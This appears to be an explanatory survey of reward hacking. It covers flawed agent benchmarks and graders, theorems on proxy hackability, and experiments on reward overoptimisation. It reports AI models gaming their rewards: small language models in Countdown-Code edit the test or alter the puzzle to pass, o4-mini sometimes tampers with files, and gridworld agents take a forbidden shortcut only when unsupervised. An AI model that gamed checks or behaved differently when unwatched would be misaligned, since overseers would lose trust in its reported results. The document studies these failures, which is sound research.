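In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Seven had flaws in how they checked whether an agent had succeeded, and a partly different seven had flaws in the tasks themselves.

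Some of the flaws raised or lowered scores substantially. An agent that does nothing succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service test, because some requests are impossible, for which the grader only checks that nothing has changed. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld's web browser section, one agent scored 28 points lower because websites had changed since the test's release.

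The share of faulty tasks is usually lower than the share of faulty benchmarks, because a benchmark contains hundreds of tasks and can fail a check because of a few. The figure of seven out of ten benchmarks is therefore not directly comparable to Knox and colleagues' seven out of nine for driving rewards. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in maths and 14.1% in coding to 42.2% in safety.

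These figures include unclear instructions and broken software as well as bad grading. In maths, instructions caused 65% of the major problems. The source of the fault matters less for training, because a model that interprets an ambiguous question reasonably and gets no reward has wrongly been marked as failing, whichever part of the task is to blame.

The automated auditor also makes mistakes. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the stricter figure held for every flagged task, the 25.7% would fall to about 19%. The auditor misses problems too. On Terminal-Bench 2, a version that could also read records of agents' attempts found only 14 of 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that auditing 50 complex biology tasks cost under $15.

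*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated attacker that looked for ways to score highly on ten agent benchmarks without doing the work. It reached near-perfect scores on nine. Most of the decisive flaws were in the design of the whole benchmark, typically because the grader relied on something the agent could alter. One such flaw can make every task exploitable, even if each task's own tests are sound.

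Up to three rounds of automatic repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10% on the four benchmarks that better separated the agent from the grader, and to zero on two of them. On most of the other benchmarks, BenchJack soon found a way around the repairs.

BenchJack shows what a determined attacker can do, but models usually attempt far less. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mainly found tests that correct solutions fail, although the BenchJack paper cites it as evidence that more than half of a sample of tasks had tests that wrong solutions could pass.

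### The private tasks used in training

Developers try to keep benchmarks out of training, so these audits are evidence about training tasks only to the extent that those tasks resemble the benchmarks. AI companies keep most of their training tasks private. No company or supplier appears to have published what share of its training tasks have faulty graders, or how often its graders wrongly pass or fail a solution.

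Barber and Denain's article for the research organisation Epoch AI gives the best public description of private training tasks. It draws on accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training environments. An environment is the setting in which a model works, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, and it may support one task or hundreds. Many of the private tasks resemble public ones. In some, the model must fix a bug so that tests pass, as in SWE-bench Verified, and in others it must use a simulated website or spreadsheet, as in several agent benchmarks. The same suppliers often build both private and public tasks. An employee of one start-up estimated that it received ten to twenty times as many requests for training environments as for benchmarks.

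There are reasons to expect private graders to be better. Buyers typically pay $200 to $2,000 for a task, and one supplier estimates that training then uses about $2,400 of computing on it, so a faulty task wastes a lot of money. The people Barber and Denain consulted consistently ranked resistance to gaming as their most important quality criterion, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to check for it. However, people who sell environments have an interest in saying this.

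There are also reasons to expect private training environments to be worse than public benchmarks. Outsiders can inspect a public benchmark and report its faults, as they did with SWE-bench, but they cannot check a private environment. Suppliers find it hard to maintain quality as they produce more tasks, and one laboratory researcher complained of "a large amount of useless bad environments". Demand is growing fastest for office tasks, where success is often harder to define than in maths.

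Open training sets such as CodeContests and R2E-Gym provide some evidence, although companies may not use them or may fix them first. In R2E-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks, the attacker described by Gupta and Joshi found a wrong repair that passed on at least 25% of tasks. In their survey, they found no study of how errors in agents' graders affect training.

One common quality check would catch many false failures but few false passes. Several of the people Barber and Denain consulted want a model to pass a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, before they use the task for training. This would screen out a CodeContests problem whose tests reject every program that is correct. But the check counts false passes as successes, so a task whose tests reject all correct programs and accept one kind of wrong program can meet the threshold and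 then reward only wrong programs.

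## Whether every imperfect reward can be gamed

The counts so far come from people who checked rewards and graders one at a time. Skalse and colleagues instead proved mathematically that almost every reward that differs from the true objective is hackable if the system can follow any policy, including policies that act partly at random.

Their definition compares two reward functions in the same environment. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its average return under the other. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

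J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. According to the theorem, two rewards avoid this only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second exception.) A reward that gives every policy the same return is useless for training, so a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

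### Why a bad change exists

A policy's average return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. The return is therefore linear in these frequencies, so a given change in them always changes the return by the same amount.

Suppose a robot cleans the attic x times a week and the kitchen y times. Each cleaning is worth one point to the owner, so the true value is x + y, but the proxy is x because it counts only attic cleanings. If the robot cleans the attic one more time and the kitchen two fewer times, the proxy rises by 1 and the true value falls by 1.

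On a graph of y against x, the proxy rises fastest to the right and the true value rises fastest diagonally up and to the right, 45° away. Changes across a 180° range of directions raise the proxy, and those in 45° of that range, between straight down and diagonally down to the right, also lower the true value. A random small change that raises the proxy therefore has a one in four chance of lowering the true value. For any two rewards, this chance is the angle between them divided by 180°, so it is zero only if they point in the same direction. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show that if one first removes any differences between the rewards that cannot matter in the environment, an angle of zero means the rewards rank policies identically.

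The robot must also be able to change its behavior in a way that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Skalse and colleagues proved that it can if its policy takes every action at least occasionally, because small adjustments to such a policy can shift how often it visits each state and takes each action there, in any direction the environment allows.

By this definition, a proxy 1° away from the true reward is just as hackable as one 90° away, although at 1° only one in 180 of the changes that raise the proxy would lower the true reward. Nearly 100% of imperfect rewards in any field would therefore count as hackable, so a survey of hackability could not distinguish bad proxies from good ones.

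### Random policies and short lists

The theorem depends on random policies. Knox's reward gives 10 points for a completed drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It would be unhackable if a car could only do the same one of the three every time. But a car that completes some trips and crashes on others is a random mixture of the best policy and the worst. If it completes five trips in six and crashes on the other, its average reward is 0, the same as for staying parked. People would demand a far higher success rate before they preferred driving to parking, so the reward wrongly ranks driving above parking for every car whose success rate is between five in six and the rate people would demand.

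In the three-room house, a proxy that counted the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen was unhackable for a robot that either cleans a room or leaves it. The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also decide by tossing a coin. If the robot always cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's reward. If it cleans only the attic, and only when the coin lands heads, it averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the owner's reward by 0.5.

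For any finite list of policies, by contrast, useful unhackable proxies with a different ranking exist. They turn some of the owner's preferences into ties without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this part of the proof, which fails if the policies' frequencies all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a useful proxy with a different ranking must rank the policies in exactly the reverse order.

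Whether a proxy is safe can depend on values the designer does not know. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy gives one point for each room. Skalse and colleagues show that this proxy is unhackable if the robot does not randomise. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 points to the kitchen's 1 but is worth only 2.5 to the owner.

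Learning algorithms often adjust the probabilities of actions gradually, so a short list of policies seldom covers all the ones they can reach. Ignoring all policies with a low proxy return, or allowing only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't restore safety, because the theorem still applies.

### Shaping that leaves the ranking unchanged

A proxy can rank policies in the same order as the true objective even if its reward values are quite different. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a potential assigned to each state, never changes the best policy. The rest of the ranking also stays the same, because shaping changes the return of every policy that starts in the same state by the same amount.

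In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that must travel along four positions to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, except the last one, into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point, and riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around the starting point.

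The designer can repair the reward by assigning potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal. A backward move then loses the 3 points that the forward move gained, so going forward and back loses 2 points overall, as it did before the shaping. Riding straight to the goal earns 106 points instead of 97. Every other route from the start to the goal also gains 9 points, so the ranking of routes stays the same.

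Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows enough about the environment to rule this out. A designer who adds a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for changing lanes therefore needs a separate argument that the addition is harmless.

### A hackable reward can still help

The theorem shows only that a bad change exists, not that training will make that change or that the proxy's best policy is bad. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

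Part of the reason is that Skalse and colleagues define hackability symmetrically, so a pair of rewards also counts as hackable if some policy does badly on the proxy and very well on the true objective. Their example is a dishwashing agent that could in principle solve climate change. Its reward gives it no reason to do so, but that isn't a dangerous loophole. They suggest that future definitions could ignore small losses of true value, or weight each misranked pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it.

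Even when the loss is real, training on the proxy may be better than not training. Suppose the robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen can work ten hours a week, and the attic takes two hours and the kitchen one. At first it cleans only the kitchen, four times a week, which is worth 4 points to the owner. Training then rewards only attic cleaning. The robot first uses its six idle hours to clean the attic three times, which raises the true value to 7. After that, each extra attic cleaning replaces two kitchen cleanings, which is the (+1, −2) change from before. The policy that maximizes the proxy cleans only the attic, five times a week, for a true value of 5, which is still more than the original 4.

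The owner ends up with more points than at the start, but fewer than the 7 available halfway through and far fewer than the 10 that cleaning only the kitchen would give. If the robot had already been cleaning the kitchen eight times a week, the same proxy would have lowered the owner's score from 8 points to 5. The reward functions and the environment are identical in the two cases, so the proxy's hackability is the same in both.

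Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object for this reason to theories that measure only how far a policy falls short of the best one. They call an outcome detrimental only if it is worse than deploying no agent, and a detrimental outcome may still be as minor as a broken vase.

Karwowski and colleagues explain why the true value often rises before it falls. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90° and the policy has room to change in every direction, the first improvements on the proxy also improve the true value. Once the policy reaches a limit, such as the ten-hour week, further gains on the proxy require trade-offs, which may lower the true value. The true value fell this way in 19.3% of their simulated cases.

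They also prove that a designer can avoid the fall by stopping early. The rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the rewards. It stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the frequencies drops below sin θ times the size of the reward. In the cleaning example, θ is 45°, so the threshold is 0.71. The gain is 1 while the robot has idle time and about 0.45 (1/√5) afterwards, so training stops at 7 points. To use the rule, the designer has to know roughly how wrong the proxy is.

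*Correlated Proxies* offers a different guarantee. Its method starts with a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward, and penalises the trained system for departing from that policy's behaviour. A suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty.

An imperfect reward can also hinder training without being gamed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that giving a mediocre score to a bad output can stall training near that output, even when the best output still scores highest.

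### Proxies that leave something out

With stronger assumptions, theory can predict harm as well as its possibility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a world with several attributes that a person values and a proxy that includes only some of them. They prove that optimising the proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off, under these conditions:

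- The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one indefinitely means lowering another.
- Trade-offs get worse as they go on, so that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- The system optimises the proxy as far as possible, and nobody revises the proxy along the way.

The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The true value is the sum of all four, and the proxy is the sum of the first two. The numbers below are based on the assumptions that diversity and well-being start high and that no attribute can fall below zero.

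| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The final loss is small because diversity and well-being stop falling at zero. From a poorer start, with all four attributes at 1, the same end point would be a large improvement. Under the theorem, loss is unlimited only if an omitted attribute can keep falling and the system gains something from each further fall.

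Rewarding ad revenue and engagement helps at the start, when both are low and easy to raise. By the midway row, all four attributes are at 5 and equally worth raising, so the total cannot improve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer can steadily improve the outcome by updating the proxy to include whatever is currently most worth raising, as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. Improvement is also possible if the system holds every omitted attribute constant, but that is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has listed.

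Knox and colleagues closely studied ten driving rewards and found that all of them omitted something that matters, so incomplete proxies are common. The other conditions are harder to confirm. Real training stops well short of complete optimisation, and designers who work by trial and error revise their proxies.

Adding a term to a reward can do as much harm as leaving one out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for a step on the way to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points, but the agent then needs 1,000 steps to get back to where it can try again, for an average of about 1 point per step. If the proxy also gives 50 points, or 5% of the main reward, for every step spent at a halfway point, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever, so the agent never reaches the goal and its true return is zero.

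### Goals that no reward can express

Some objectives have no correct reward function of the standard kind, in which each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this with several examples, including a task in which an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep to it.

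Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. For instance, a robot might clean two rooms a day, each with either a vacuum or a mop, for an owner who wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped but doesn't care which. If vacuuming and mopping earn v₁ and m₁ in the first room and v₂ and m₂ in the second, the two acceptable policies earn v₁ + m₂ and m₁ + v₂, while the two unacceptable ones earn v₁ + v₂ and m₁ + m₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

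The difficulty disappears if the robot's state records which tool it used in the first room, because the reward can then favour using the other one. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward can also make any single policy the best. The limits concern sets and rankings of policies. In one environment with two states and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that only 12 of the 24 possible rankings correspond to any reward.

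Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting, and checked whether a reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. Random sets may not resemble tasks that anyone wants done, so these results do not show how often real designers face the problem. Designers can use the method to check whether a suitable reward exists if the environment is finite and fully known.

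*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which maximising a sum of rewards can represent a person's goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude goals involving outcomes with no common measure. Someone who would never trade a pedestrian's safety for a passenger's comfort has such a goal. A car that maximises a reward giving both a finite weight will always accept some small enough risk to the pedestrian in return for a smoother ride.

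## How often training on a flawed reward makes results worse

Researchers can measure how often training on a flawed reward makes results worse by using simulations in which they know both the true reward and the proxy. The rates they report range from about a fifth to just over half, but the rates measure different things because each group chose its own flawed rewards and baseline.

### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

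Pan and colleagues wrote their nine proxies for the Atari game Riverraid and for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest. They counted a proxy as misaligned if the larger networks earned less true reward than the smaller ones.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell |
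|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Wrong measure | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | Wrong weight | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong measure | Yes, abruptly |
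| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weight | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting, not points | Wrong measure | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Wrong measure | Yes, gradually |

A proxy with a wrong weight includes the right concerns but weights one too heavily or too lightly. A proxy with the wrong measure uses a different quantity to capture the same goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitored speeds only on its highways, its traffic controller could push congestion onto local streets.

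Only one of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four wrong measures and the single wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this one is plausible because an agent still loses some reward for neglecting an underweighted concern and loses none for neglecting an omitted one. If the pattern holds, it is worrying for driving, where Knox and colleagues found that all ten rewards they studied closely left something out.

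Some of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the epidemic simulation, the agent set social distancing rules, and its proxy reward covered health and the economy but not politics. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues scored this as worse because strict rules with few visible infections may provoke unrest.

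In the diabetes simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the true objective was the cost to a patient with little money. Pan and colleagues assumed $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks used more than that for each visit they avoided, which made the result worse on the true objective, although a patient who cared only about health would have considered it an improvement.

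The count could also be higher than five. The Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement passed the test of network size but failed when training ran longer. The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell.

### Why parking a car raises the average speed

The proxy that replaced commuting time with average speed is the one that led larger networks to park a car on the highway ramp. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that nine cars are on the highway and the agent's car is on the ramp. If the agent stays put, the nine others drive at 30 metres per second, and the average speed of all ten is

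(9 × 30 + 0)/10 = 27 m/s.

If it merges, everyone has to slow down to 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. The proxy therefore prefers parking.

Parking the agent's car raises the average speed but eventually increases total commuting time. On a 1.5 km stretch, each car takes 60 seconds at the lower speed, or 600 seconds for all ten. With the agent's car parked, the other nine take 50 seconds each, or 450 in total. Parking is therefore worse once the tenth driver has been stuck for more than 150 seconds, and the total keeps growing for as long as the car stays there, while the average speed remains 27 m/s.

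The flaw matters only if there are more than five cars on the highway. With n highway cars and the same speeds, parking gives an average speed of 30n/(n + 1), compared with 25 for merging. In a simulation with four highway cars, parking would give an average of 24, so the same reward function would have favoured merging.

Checking for a positive correlation with the true reward would not catch every such proxy. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs for policies from early in training and for those with the highest proxy reward. Of the four proxies they tested, only the merging proxy had a negative correlation. Pairs of rewards with a very high correlation caused no problems, but the true reward sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive.

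### Random rewards in small worlds

Pan and colleagues' result of five in nine depends on which errors they thought of. Karwowski and colleagues instead generated their errors at random. They built thousands of test cases from small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with at most about a thousand states. For each world they drew two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁, took R₀ as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in more and more of the other:

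R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁

They measured how wrong a proxy was by its angle to the true reward. Two long lists of random numbers are usually almost at right angles. If they also have the same magnitude, the blend's angle to the true reward is arctan(t/(1 − t)), which is 6° at t = 0.1, 45° at t = 0.5 and 84° at t = 0.9.

Karwowski and colleagues then increased the optimisation pressure, λ. At λ = 0 the policy acts at random, and at λ = 1 it always takes the best action according to the proxy. In one of their two methods, the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the highest proxy return achievable after that action and λ = e^(−α).

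Suppose a robot does one job and then stops. Tidying has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6, scrubbing has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1, and doing nothing has a reward of 0 on both.

| Pressure λ | Tidies | Scrubs | Does nothing | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.74 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
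| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

At first the robot mostly learns not to stand idle, which raises both the true return and the proxy return. Later it learns to prefer tidying to scrubbing, which raises the proxy return but lowers the true one. The drop is the highest true return minus the final one, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Here it is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15.

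The true return dropped in this way in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure includes drops of any size, even in cases like the robot's, where the fully trained policy (0.60) is still better than the random one (0.53). It is therefore the share of cases in which training went on too long, but training may have done more harm than good in far fewer cases.

The cases also appear to come from only about 1,520 independent pairs of random rewards. Each pair supplied ten blends, and the counts in the paper's appendix imply that the total includes both ways of applying pressure.

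A more serious problem is that designers' errors are systematic. A designer who forgets pedestrians, or who rewards progress without considering crashes, makes the same mistake in every state where it applies. A random reward is a little too high in one state and a little too low in the next, and much of this may cancel out along a trajectory. On the other hand, the sample includes blends near t = 1, which have almost nothing to do with the task and which no designer would choose. Harm was less likely at small angles, so the 19.3% depends on how many proxies of each angle were sampled, and nobody knows the angles of the rewards that people write.

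The optimisation was also unrealistic. In a world with a few hundred states, a computer can find the exact best policy for the proxy. Training in a large environment usually stops well short of that, which may avoid some of the drops. But a large environment also offers more ways to exploit a proxy. The experiment is good evidence that a rise followed by a fall is common across many kinds of small environment, but it can't reliably show how often this happens elsewhere.

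### A general rate of 21.3%

The preprint *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that experts found reward hacking in 21.3% of 2,156 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The rate was 28.7% in Atari games and 16.2% in simulated robot control.

This is a share of episodes, so it is closer to an exploit rate than a rate of harm. It also depends heavily on what the sample included. Shihab and colleagues built three of the 15 environments specifically to elicit reward hacking. They treated energy efficiency as the robots' true objective, but researchers usually train such robots to move fast, so a robot that ran as its reward intended could count as a failure. Their categories of hacking also include a navigation agent that takes an inefficient path. They rated 82% of the cases as low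 or medium in severity and fewer than 4% as critical. Critical cases made up less than 1% of all episodes.

A larger sample of 15,247 episodes gives a hacking rate of 23.7%, but 13,091 of those episodes had no human check. Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacking if at least three of their own six automatic detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and call the result exploratory. About one in five of the detectors' alarms was false on the episodes that experts had labelled.

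The preprint is also inconsistent about the expert sample. One passage describes training a comparison method on "the 2,156 expert-annotated non-hacking episodes", but if 21.3% of those episodes involved hacking, about 460 should have been excluded.

In January 2026 the researchers replaced the preprint with a version titled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Its abstract keeps the 2,156 episodes but omits the 21.3% and the larger sample. It describes a new detection method, which alters superficial features such as formatting to see whether the score changes. Yet the new method's precision (78.4%) and recall (81.7%) are identical to those the first version reported for its six detectors. The 54.6% reduction in hacking is also unchanged, and the abstract does not explain why the figures match. The 21.3% is therefore unreliable, even for the environments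 it came from.

The first version has a more useful comparison, in which Shihab and colleagues varied three properties of the reward across 600 runs in purpose-built environments. A closer match to the true objective cut hacking by 31 percentage points, frequent rewards cut it by 19, and a more complex reward raised it by 9. The direction of the first effect agrees with Karwowski and colleagues' finding about angles. The doubts about the detectors apply to these results too.

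### Rewards learned from people's preferences

For tasks such as writing a good summary, designers rarely write a reward function. They ask people to compare pairs of outputs, train a reward model to predict which one people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward model is the proxy, and it is reliable only for outputs like those it was trained on. As reinforcement learning changes the outputs, the reward model may have to score some that are unlike any people compared.

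Pan and colleagues cite two early studies in which performance on the true objective suffered. In a 2018 experiment on three Atari games, agents trained against a fixed reward model ended up with high predicted scores and low actual ones. In a 2020 study, a language model trained too hard against a reward model wrote summaries that people liked less.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because asking people about every output would have cost too much, they let one large "gold" reward model play the part of the people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, trained language models against those, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

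R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the score reaches its peak of 1.36 at d = 2.7, falls to 0.98 at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 7.4. Everything after the peak is wasted effort or worse. The decline was less steep for larger reward models and for those trained on more comparisons.

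This controlled experiment used models that are now several generations old, and it treated another model's ratings as the truth. It shows that over-optimisation follows a regular curve, but not where the peak lies for a current system. Omitting the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) cites evidence of similar over-optimisation in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons.

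*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models trained in medicine and science on scores from rubric graders, which are also proxy rewards. With weak graders, the training score rose a lot, but scores from stronger graders did not improve to match. The models exploited the weak graders more as training went on, in a few recurring ways. For example, a weak grader might give full credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, or treat something the answer only implied as if it had been stated.

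Stronger graders reduced this considerably but did not eliminate it. Even strong graders that followed a rubric preferred some answers that judges without one rated worse overall. This suggests that the rubrics were also partly at fault, since a better grader cannot make up for a rubric that omits something important.

### Small language models that can edit the test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, makes it easy to tell the proxy reward from the true one. It gave language models an arithmetic puzzle and the test program that marks the answer. A model might have to make 22 from the numbers 3, 5 and 7, using each once, and 3 × 5 + 7 is a correct answer. The model submits one file with the puzzle and its answer, and another with the test. The proxy reward is one point if the test passes.

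The model can therefore earn its point by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test to accept any answer. The true reward, which is not used in training, checks the answer against the original puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight small models directly on this proxy. Two learned to exploit its loophole, while the other six got better at the real puzzle even though the loophole was available throughout training.

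The result changed when the models first learned by imitation, as is common before reinforcement learning. The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini model and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these cheated, because o4-mini sometimes tampered with the files when it could not find an answer. After imitating the solutions, the models still hardly ever cheated, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several began exploiting the loophole. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated when trained directly, now cheated in 96% of cases when it gave its most likely answer and in 85% when its answers were sampled at random.

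Some models stopped improving at the puzzle and began cheating instead. Others gave up correct methods they already had, and their true score fell during training.

Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, almost never cheated even after imitating the same data. The researchers also replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the solutions in sets of 2,000 with cheats, and found that higher shares led to earlier cheating. One model that had mostly not cheated after training on the original data cheated about 80% of the time after training on these sets.

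When the researchers removed the cheats from the imitation data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated and reached a true score of about 0.78, its best under any condition tested. The reward function and environment were unchanged, so fewer than 200 examples had led the model to use the loophole almost every time before.

Penalising cheating during training also helped. When a pass obtained by cheating earned between 0.25 and 0.75 points instead of a full point, cheating fell below 20% and the true score continued to improve. Instructions not to touch the test also stopped most of the cheating, but the true score fell to about 40% with mild wording and to zero with strict wording. The penalty is easy to apply here because every cheat involves editing a file, but it would be harder to apply to a rubric grader's mistakes, which leave no such trace.

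### A wider gap without a worse result

Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. Some of these environments have a visible reward that the agent trains on and a hidden score that measures what the designer wants.

In one task, the agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden square. This always lowers its hidden score, but it lowers the visible reward only if a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut when unsupervised. In another task, a boat earns points for crossing arrows around a track, and the hidden score measures its progress around the track. The models learned to move back and forth over one arrow.

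| Task | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 7 billion parameters, two of three runs | 25 | 10 |
| Absent supervisor | 14 billion parameters | 40 | 25 |
| Boat race | 7 and 14 billion parameters | 22 | about 0 |

(The largest model's runs on these two tasks ended before training had settled, because they were expensive.)

As Çağatan and Zhao stress, training opened a gap between the two scores, but the untrained models had scored near the floor on both. In the supervisor task, the larger models' hidden score ended well above where it began. A better reward might have achieved more, particularly in the boat race, where completing laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50. But neither result shows that the flawed reward made the models worse than they were before training.

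The researchers attribute the failure to the models' initial competence. A language model can read the map and head straight for the nearest reward, so it settles on the exploit before trying the intended route. The outcome did not change when the researchers gave credit for individual steps, prompted the model to explore, showed it more of its own history or encouraged more random choices. No method of assigning credit can teach a model that laps are better if it never completes one.

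In a third task, where the visible reward and the hidden score are the same, the smaller models walked into water instead of finding the goal. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the models lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering, because every step carries a small penalty. If so, the score used as the true objective in this benchmark is flawed in much the same way as the driving rewards that make a crash score higher than staying parked.

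### Wrong rewards that still produce good policies

The strongest evidence that a wrong reward can be harmless comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with wrong ones, for example by setting every reward to zero or reversing its sign so that good behaviour earned the least. The trained policies still performed well on many of the datasets.

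Both the algorithms and the data help explain this. Offline algorithms can't check what happens after an unrecorded action, so many assume a bad outcome. This pessimism encourages the system to stay in situations that the data cover, whatever the reward. In records of a hopping robot, a run ends when the robot falls, so the long runs are mostly those in which it hopped well, and the system can stay within the data for a long time only if it keeps hopping.

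The good behaviour therefore came from the datasets rather than the reward. If the records had shown mostly bad behaviour, the same pessimism would have preserved it. An online learner lacks the protection of good data, because it can collect new data wherever the proxy leads it. A good offline result is also weak evidence that the reward was right. Researchers train sepsis policies offline, for instance, so a pessimistic algorithm could produce sensible doses despite the faulty SOFA and lactate formula, by staying close to what doctors did.

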